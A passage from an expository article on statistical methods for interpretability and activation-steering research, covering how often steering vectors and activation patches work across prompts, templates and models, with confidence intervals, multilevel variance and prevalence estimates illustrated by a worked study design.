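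Bullet points, step-by-step structure and a formal tone were among the easiest styles to produce in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the hardest. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that models already tend to use and that affect the whole text. Rhyme, by contrast, matters mainly at the ends of lines. Some styles, such as emojis in Qwen and onomatopoeia in Llama, worked well in only one model.

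Subbiah and colleagues then used the vectors on 125 summarization tasks and 100 email tasks. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries, although the tweet style became stronger in both models. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because they had selected the layer and strength on the original questions, using only five for each setting, which probably inflated the scores there somewhat. They also used a different judge and rating scale for the new tasks. Even so, a vector that adds headings to an answer about exercise may not add them to a summary, and testing more questions about exercise would not reveal this.

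Combining vectors caused further losses. With two styles at once, the average score for a style fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the combination method. With four, most methods produced little or no sign of the requested styles.

A vector can also change text in unintended ways. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models on 11 behaviours and had a language model rate 15 other properties of the answers, such as formality and depth of reasoning. Of the 495 combinations of model, behaviour and property, 424 (86%) showed a statistically significant change. Steered answers were more ambiguous in 94% of the ambiguity tests and more contradictory in 91% of the contradiction tests. Formality fell in 46% of its tests and rose in 30%.

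With so many answers, even small changes can be statistically significant, but the increases in ambiguity and contradiction were also large and consistent. Comparing them with the effects of random vectors would help show whether these increases are specific to the steered behaviours.

Adarsh and colleagues tried to undo six of the changes by adding a second vector for the affected property. This restored the original rating in 78% of the cases they selected, and the model still preferred the same one of the two answers in about 93%. The 78% is probably optimistic. They chose answers whose rating had moved from one end of a three-point scale to the other, then raised the strength of the second vector until the rating returned or they had tried every strength. The judge agreed only moderately with a human rater, so some of these extreme ratings might have moved back anyway, through regression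 toward the mean. In ordinary use, someone would also have to find the affected answers before correcting them.

### Adapting the steering to each input

If inputs respond differently to steering, a researcher could adjust it for each one. Tan and colleagues used the same layer for every dataset because the layer with the best average result was nearly always the same. But Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, found that the best layer varied between individual inputs. On average, it was 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama-2, which has 32 layers, and 6.5 layers away in Qwen-1.5, which has 40.

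They trained a small network to predict the best layer from the prompt. They also combined this network with *Learning to Steer* (2025), a method in which another small network predicts a separate steering vector for each input. The table gives the share of inputs whose slope was not positive. The multiple-choice figures are averages over 13 of the behaviours that Tan and colleagues studied.

| Model and task | Average vector, fixed layer | Average vector, predicted layer | Predicted vector, fixed layer | Predicted vector and layer |
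|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, multiple choice | 24.6% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-1.5, multiple choice | 16.7% | 14.6% | 12.5% | 8.2% |
| Llama-2, truthful written answers | 36.2% | 35.3% | 30.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen-1.5, truthful written answers | 37.7% | 33.4% | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| Llama-2, safe written answers | 52.3% | 44.1% | 56.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen-1.5, safe written answers | 33.3% | 31.0% | 31.2% | 30.8% |

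On multiple-choice questions, adapting the steering clearly reduces reversals, and in Llama-2 the combined method removes about two thirds of them. Predicting the layer while using the average vector also helped when Gadgil and colleagues added instructions to the prompts, but only by 2 to 5 percentage points. The networks learned from other questions in the same dataset, so these results do not show that the networks would work for an unfamiliar behaviour.

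The improvement on written answers is much smaller, and at least 29% of inputs still do not shift in the intended direction. The multiple-choice format may explain part of the difference. A network that predicts a new vector for each question could learn which letter goes with the behaviour and push the model toward that letter. This would prevent reversals on the multiple-choice test without making the model more likely to show the behaviour in free text.

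The shares also show only the net change. Moving to another layer could correct the steering for some inputs and reverse it for others that the fixed layer had steered correctly. To know whether adaptation is safe for a particular input, a researcher has to compare that input's slopes under both methods.

Another approach is to keep several vectors and choose one for each input. *IDEEA* (2026) groups training activations into clusters and links each cluster that shows the behaviour to one that does not. For a new input, it can use the direction for the nearest cluster. This might suit the datasets whose slopes form two separate groups, because a single average direction fits neither well.

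### Repeating a method on other models

The same problem arises across models as well as across prompts. In a systematic replication, *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) took three methods that earlier researchers had tested on a few models and tried them on many more.

DoLa is a method meant to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. Its developers reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On questions with one correct option, accuracy rose from 26% to 32% for the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, confirming a benefit in that model, and from 23% to 26% for Pythia. Accuracy did not change for five of the other models and fell for three, even with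 the best setting the researchers found for each model.

They tested the other two methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Both methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector, so that a model will, for instance, give the opposite of a word without seeing examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads. A task vector is the activation at one layer, copied from a prompt that contains examples.

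Da Silva and colleagues compared the results on 11 tasks with each model's accuracy when given five examples in its prompt. Function vectors with the standard settings recovered at least 90% of that accuracy in only 20% of model-task combinations. Searching for the best strength and number of heads raised this to 52%, while task vectors met the same threshold in 35%. The researchers chose the best layer for each combination after seeing the results, which biases these figures upward. They measured accuracy over sets of word pairs, so the figures do not show which individual words a vector helped or harmed.

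Function vectors worked better on average in post-trained models than in base models, but task vectors worked worse. Da Silva and colleagues compared many architectural features of the models and found no clear pattern that explained why a method worked in one model and failed in another.

Tan and colleagues had found more consistency between models. Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama-2 tended to be easy to steer in Qwen-1.5 too, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so they described steerability as mostly a property of the dataset. The two studies' different methods may explain some of the disagreement, but a rank correlation also ignores the size of the effects. If every slope in a second model were a tenth as large, the datasets would keep the same order and the correlation would be perfect, even though the vectors would hardly work in that model.

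## Estimating how much of a model's behaviour an effect covers

To estimate how often an intervention works, a researcher has to define a population of inputs, draw prompts from it at random and count the successes. The sampling often goes wrong, and the usual formulas can then give a margin of error that is far too small.

### Drawing prompts from a stated population

For sentences built from templates, the researcher can test every sentence or a random sample from the complete list. For a wider population, such as English sentences in which one person gives something to another, she could draw sentences at random from a large collection of text and keep those that fit a written definition. The success rate she measures would then apply to sentences of that kind in that collection, with common wordings counting for more than rare ones. The same patch may have a different success rate on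 a list of 100 different wordings that all count equally, because that list is a different population.

A claim also covers a set of interventions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the score from a patching or ablation experiment as an estimate of an average over a population of inputs and a population of interventions, and asks researchers to declare both. The choice of interventions can change the score a great deal. In one of Asiaee's tests, a simplified copy of a small digit-reading network kept half of the units in one layer. In both networks, Asiaee replaced some of those units' values with their values on another image. The two networks gave the same answer 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

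Prompts selected because an intervention worked on them can't show how often it works, even if there are many of them. A researcher who tries prompts until she has ten successes will need about 33 attempts if the intervention works on 30% of the prompt population, and about 200 if it works on 5%. Readers who see only the ten successes can't tell which rate is true. To estimate the rate, she has to count every prompt she tried, including those she abandoned because the result was unclear, just as a consecutive case series in medicine includes every eligible patient.

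Many studies keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. This is often sensible, but it changes the population being studied. If the model gets 80% of prompts right and a patch works on 90% of those, the researcher has evidence that it works on 72% of the original prompts and no evidence about the 20% left out.

### Confidence limits for a rate

Suppose a researcher draws one prompt at random and the patch works on it. The two-sided 95% confidence interval for the share of prompts in the population on which the patch works runs from 2.5% to 100%, which rules out very little. The lower limit is 2.5% because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, and a patch that worked on only 2.5% of prompts would still succeed on a single random draw 2.5% of the time. If she instead picked the prompt for its striking result, it does not support even this lower limit.

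If all n randomly drawn prompts succeed, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/n).

| Prompts, all successful | Lower 95% limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 64 | 94% |
| 300 | 98.8% |

Shih and colleagues got a result like the one in the fifth row. When they replaced the final token's activations after every remaining layer with those from a correct prompt, the model chose the target answer on all 64 test prompts. If those prompts were drawn independently from a population, the patch works on at least about 94% of that population.

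Doctors use a quick version of this calculation for complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that if none of n patients has had a complication, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. With no failures in 300 independent prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. The table above gives a slightly higher limit of 1.2% because it allows for error on both sides, while this rule puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side.

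Mixed results also give wide intervals. If a patch works on 14 of 20 prompts, the exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from 46% to 88%. Narrowing the interval to about 5 percentage points on either side of the estimate would take around 320 prompts.

These limits assume that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. If she checks the interval after every prompt and stops when it looks good, she will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often she checks them. In GPT-2 small, restoring 13 heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit recovered 97% of the preference for the right name on average. Asiaee needed 102 prompts to establish an average of at least 90%, and 357 for at least 95%. A simpler type of sequence, which doesn't adjust for how little the scores vary, needed 1,875 prompts for the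 lower threshold.

These figures are average recoveries, not the share of prompts on which the patch works. Asiaee sets scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1, so a patch that pushes the model toward the wrong name gets the same score as one that does nothing. Asiaee also acknowledges that a precise estimate doesn't show that the score measures the right thing.

### Treating chosen sentences as all sentences

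In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described a mistake he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) explains it with Clark's thought experiment. Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well overall. One experimenter picks a set of nouns and a set of verbs at random, tests many people and finds that they spell the nouns better. A second experimenter uses different words and finds the opposite. Both results are statistically significant, and both would recur with new participants as long as each experimenter kept the same words.

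Each experimenter has learned something about the particular words tested and mistaken it for a fact about all nouns and verbs. Their statistics allow for the chance that other people would have performed differently, but not that other words would have been easier or harder. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that tests allowing for only one kind of variation could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended. *The generalizability crisis* extends this criticism to tasks and research sites, which psychologists also tend to treat as fixed even when they intend to generalize beyond them.

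Ball and colleagues gave GPT-4 random lists of 20 items, each either "mango" or "peach", and asked how many times "mango" appeared. It answered correctly in 48.2% of 500 trials, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points by the usual formula. When they moved the list before the question, accuracy rose to 76.2%. With the original wording but the words "airedale" and "aspidistra", it fell to 29.6%. The margin of error was reasonable for new mango-and-peach lists under the same wording, but useless for estimating how accurately GPT-4 counts in general. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the same statistical problem applies to newer ones.

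### How much information templates provide

The fallacy is especially tempting with templates, because a computer can fill them with names and produce a thousand prompts in a moment. Suppose a researcher writes 20 templates, makes 50 prompts from each and patches all 1,000. Prompts from the same template share their wording and the order of the names, and a model's circuit may depend on both, so their results tend to agree. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template, and m is the number of prompts per template, n prompts carry about as much information as

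n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, this is 1000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5), or about 39. If the patch works half the time, the margin of error is 16 percentage points instead of 3.

A correlation of 0.5 means that templates differ a lot. It would be about that high if the patch worked on 85% of prompts in half of the templates and on 15% in the other half. Under the same correlation, the number of independent prompts depends heavily on how the researcher divides her thousand:

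| Templates | Prompts per template | Equivalent number of independent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 39 |
| 100 | 10 | 182 |
| 200 | 5 | 333 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

With 20 templates, even an unlimited number of prompts from each would provide only as much information as 40 independent prompts. The researcher would learn far more by writing new templates than by adding names to the old ones.

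The correlation also affects the upper limit on the failure rate. With no failures in 300 prompts from 20 templates, a correlation of 0.5 would make the 300 prompts equivalent to about 38 independent ones and raise the upper limit from 1% to 8%. She cannot estimate the correlation from these results because every prompt had the same outcome. The cautious choice is to count each template once, which gives an upper limit of about 14%.

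Whether the thousand prompts count as 1,000 or 39 depends on the claim. If the claim covers only sentences that these 20 templates can produce, all thousand count, because the templates are the full set rather than a sample. The number is 39 if she wants to generalize to templates she has not written. Even 39 may be too high, since templates written by one person in one afternoon are probably more alike than a random sample would be.

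Some recent evaluations of language models treat templates as a sample. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, has 150 templates with 15 problems each. To calculate a confidence interval, it draws 150 of these templates at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score with all the problems from each template drawn. It repeats this 10,000 times to measure how much the score varies. Drawing individual problems instead would have treated the 2,250 problems as independent.

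The choice of statistical method can change a conclusion. For the GSM-Symbolic benchmark, researchers turned 100 school mathematics questions into templates and made 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, reported that accuracy consistently fell on the variants, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, using a method that allows for differences between templates. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the original questions, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

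The other 12 models may also have been affected. Each model answered only 100 original questions, so a drop of a few points could easily go undetected. The many models that did worse on the variants don't independently confirm the effect, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be easier than their variants, every model would tend to show a drop.

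### Separating the sources of variation

A multilevel model estimates how much of the variation in an effect comes from templates, from prompts within a template and from repeated runs of a prompt. Let y be the difference in cheerfulness between a steered and an unsteered answer to the same prompt. For pair r on prompt p in template t,

y = μ + aₜ + bₚ + eᵣ

where μ is the average effect in the population, aₜ is the template's departure from that average, bₚ is the prompt's departure from its template, and eᵣ is chance variation between sampled answers. With T templates, P prompts per template and R pairs of answers per prompt, the variance of the estimated average is

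σ²(templates) / T + σ²(prompts) / (T × P) + σ²(runs) / (T × P × R)

Suppose the three variances are 36, 64 and 100, in squared points on the cheerfulness scale.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Pairs per prompt | Total pairs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.40 |
| 20 | 50 | 10 | 10,000 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.72 |

Ten times as many runs barely reduce the error, while spreading the original thousand over more templates nearly halves it. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) derives a version of the variance formula for benchmarks with right and wrong answers. This version has only two terms, one for prompts and one for repeated answers, and again more answers per prompt shrink only the second. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies a similar statistical model to a single fixed AI system, and can treat prompt templates as the units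 that vary.

A researcher who samples only one answer per prompt cannot separate the last two variances. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares this with Clark's fallacy, because one answer is taken to represent everything the model might have written. An apparent difference between two prompts may then be due only to sampling. Variation between inputs can also be large without any sampling. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated components' exact causal effects on single inputs and found them so variable that they recommend treating a component's effect as a random variable instead of a fixed property.

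The statistical model must also let the effect vary between inputs. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports steering results from a model with a random intercept for each stimulus. This lets stimuli start with different scores but assumes that steering moves them all by the same amount. Since many inputs can move the wrong way, this assumption may make the average effect look more certain than it is. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends adding random slopes, which let the effect differ between items, when researchers test the same items under several conditions. The equation above already lets the effect differ between items because y is a difference.

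In this example, the variance in true effects between prompts (τ² in the N-of-1 trials) is 36 + 64 = 100, so the standard deviation is 10. If the average effect is 8 points and the effects are normally distributed, steering makes answers less cheerful on about 21% of prompts. This estimate depends on the normal distribution, which would poorly describe effects that form two clusters.

### Testing each prompt and estimating the share

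Another approach is to estimate directly what share of a population has a true effect. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021) do this in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* by first testing each participant separately. They developed the method for psychology and neuroscience, but it works for any unit that researchers can sample, including prompts.

Let γ be the share of prompts with a true effect and α the test's false-positive rate. If the test detects every true effect, the expected share of significant results is γ + (1 − γ)α. Setting this equal to the observed share, k out of n, gives the estimate

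γ = (k/n − α) / (1 − α)

If 14 of 20 prompts are significant at the 0.05 level, the estimate is (0.70 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 68%. Applying the same correction to the exact interval for 14 out of 20 gives a range of 43% to 87%.

In practice, tests miss some true effects. If the test detects a share β of them, the denominator becomes β − α. With 80% power, the same 14 significant results would imply a prevalence of 0.65 / 0.75, or 87%, and with 70% power they would imply 100%. The estimate of 68% is therefore conservative. Ince and colleagues don't correct for power, because power depends on each participant's effect size, which nobody knows. They interpret the estimate as the share of the population that would give a true positive result in the same experiment.

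Testing the average effect and estimating its prevalence measure different things, and two of their simulations show how far the results can differ. In the first, effects varied widely between people around an average of zero. Of 50 simulated participants with 500 trials each, 32 had significant effects, which gives an estimated prevalence of 62%, but the test of the average correctly found no effect because the positive and negative effects cancelled. In the second, the average was above zero but each participant had only 20 trials. The average effect was significant (p = 0.008), although only 11 of the 50 participants had significant effects individually. Practically every simulated participant had some effect, but the estimated prevalence was 18% because 20 trials were too few to detect most of these effects.

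The invented steering example with six slopes of +3 and four of −2 is similar to the first simulation. An ordinary test of the average slope would give a p-value of about 0.25, even though the vector strongly affects every input. Ince and colleagues' simulations used two-sided tests, which count effects in either direction. A steering study should count the two directions separately, or inputs that move the wrong way will count as successes.

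A researcher can fix low power more easily with prompts than with people, because she can sample more answers without tiring a participant. But with enough answers, even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant, so she should also set a minimum effect size. Ince and colleagues suggest estimating the prevalence of effects above each of several sizes. When the outcome is a logit difference, she doesn't need a significance test and can count the prompts on which, for example, a patch recovers at least half of the preference.

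### From one striking prompt to a bounded claim

In the cheerfulness experiment, a steering vector made answers to "Describe a walk through your town" more cheerful in all eight pairs. Suppose the researcher now wants to run a full study of how often the vector works on similar requests.

She defines the population as the one-sentence English requests in a public collection of chatbot conversations that ask for a description of an everyday place or activity. Two assistants who have seen none of the model's answers decide which requests qualify. She draws qualifying requests at random and replaces the place or activity in each with a blank, until she has 120 different templates. She counts every wording equally, however often people use it. She leaves out the request about the town because the hypothesis came from it.

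She randomly assigns 40 templates to development and holds out the other 80. On the development templates, she chooses the layer and steering strength and checks that the rater gives consistent scores. To decide how many pairs of answers to sample, she uses the first experiment, where the differences between steered and unsteered answers had a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If other prompts are similar, she will detect an average effect of 5 points about 99% of the time with 20 pairs.

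Before running any of the held-out templates, she publishes these rules:

1. Fill each template once, with a place or activity drawn at random from a list. This gives 80 prompts from 80 templates, so there is no correlation within templates to correct for.
2. Count a prompt as a success if steered answers are significantly more cheerful, at the one-sided 0.05 level, than both unsteered answers and answers steered with random vectors of the same length.
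3. Count it as a reversal if steered answers are significantly less cheerful than unsteered ones.
4. Keep all 80 prompts in the total, and count a prompt as a failure if steering makes its answers incoherent.
5. Claim that the vector works on most such requests only if the lower 95% limit on prevalence is above 50%.

Suppose the vector succeeds on 60 prompts, reverses on 6 and does neither on 14. The success rate is 75%, with an interval from 64% to 84%. Correcting for false positives gives a prevalence of (0.75 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 74%, with an interval from 62% to 83%. This passes the fifth rule. With 45 successes, the estimate would have been 54% with a lower limit of about 42%, so she could not have claimed that the vector works on most requests.

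The reversals are probably not all false positives. Steering has no true effect in the intended direction on about 21 of the 80 prompts. If it had no effect at all on those 21, about one would appear as a reversal by chance. She can report that, at the chosen layer and strength, the vector makes this model's answers more cheerful on an estimated 74% of wordings in the population. She should also report that it significantly reduced cheerfulness on 7.5% of the prompts (interval 3% to 16%).

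A study of this size reveals little about rare failures. If the researcher also checks for answers that are cheerful about someone's death and finds none among the 80 prompts, the true rate could still be almost 4%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 independent prompts with no such answers.

She can look for failures more efficiently by sampling more heavily where she expects them, as long as she corrects for this afterwards. Asiaee does this for interventions, and the same arithmetic works for prompts. Suppose 10% of the population concerns illness or death. She draws half of a new sample from the whole population and half from this group, so the group makes up 55% of the sample. Each prompt from the group gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.55, or 0.18, and each of the others gets 0.90 / 0.45, or 2. If the vector fails on 40% of the group and 10% of the rest,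 the unweighted failure rate in the sample would be 26.5%, but the weighted rate would be 13%, the correct rate for the population. However, weighting can make the estimate of the overall rate less precise. In one of Asiaee's tests, this kind of sampling doubled the number of trials needed to confirm a high success rate.

These intervals apply only to the sampled population, so the study gives no rate for requests in French, requests late in a long conversation, or requests people will make to chatbots next year. The study also assumes that prompts arrive at random, but a user may be trying to defeat the steering. If 7.5% of wordings reverse the effect, a user who tries random wordings one after another will need about 13 attempts on average to find one that does.
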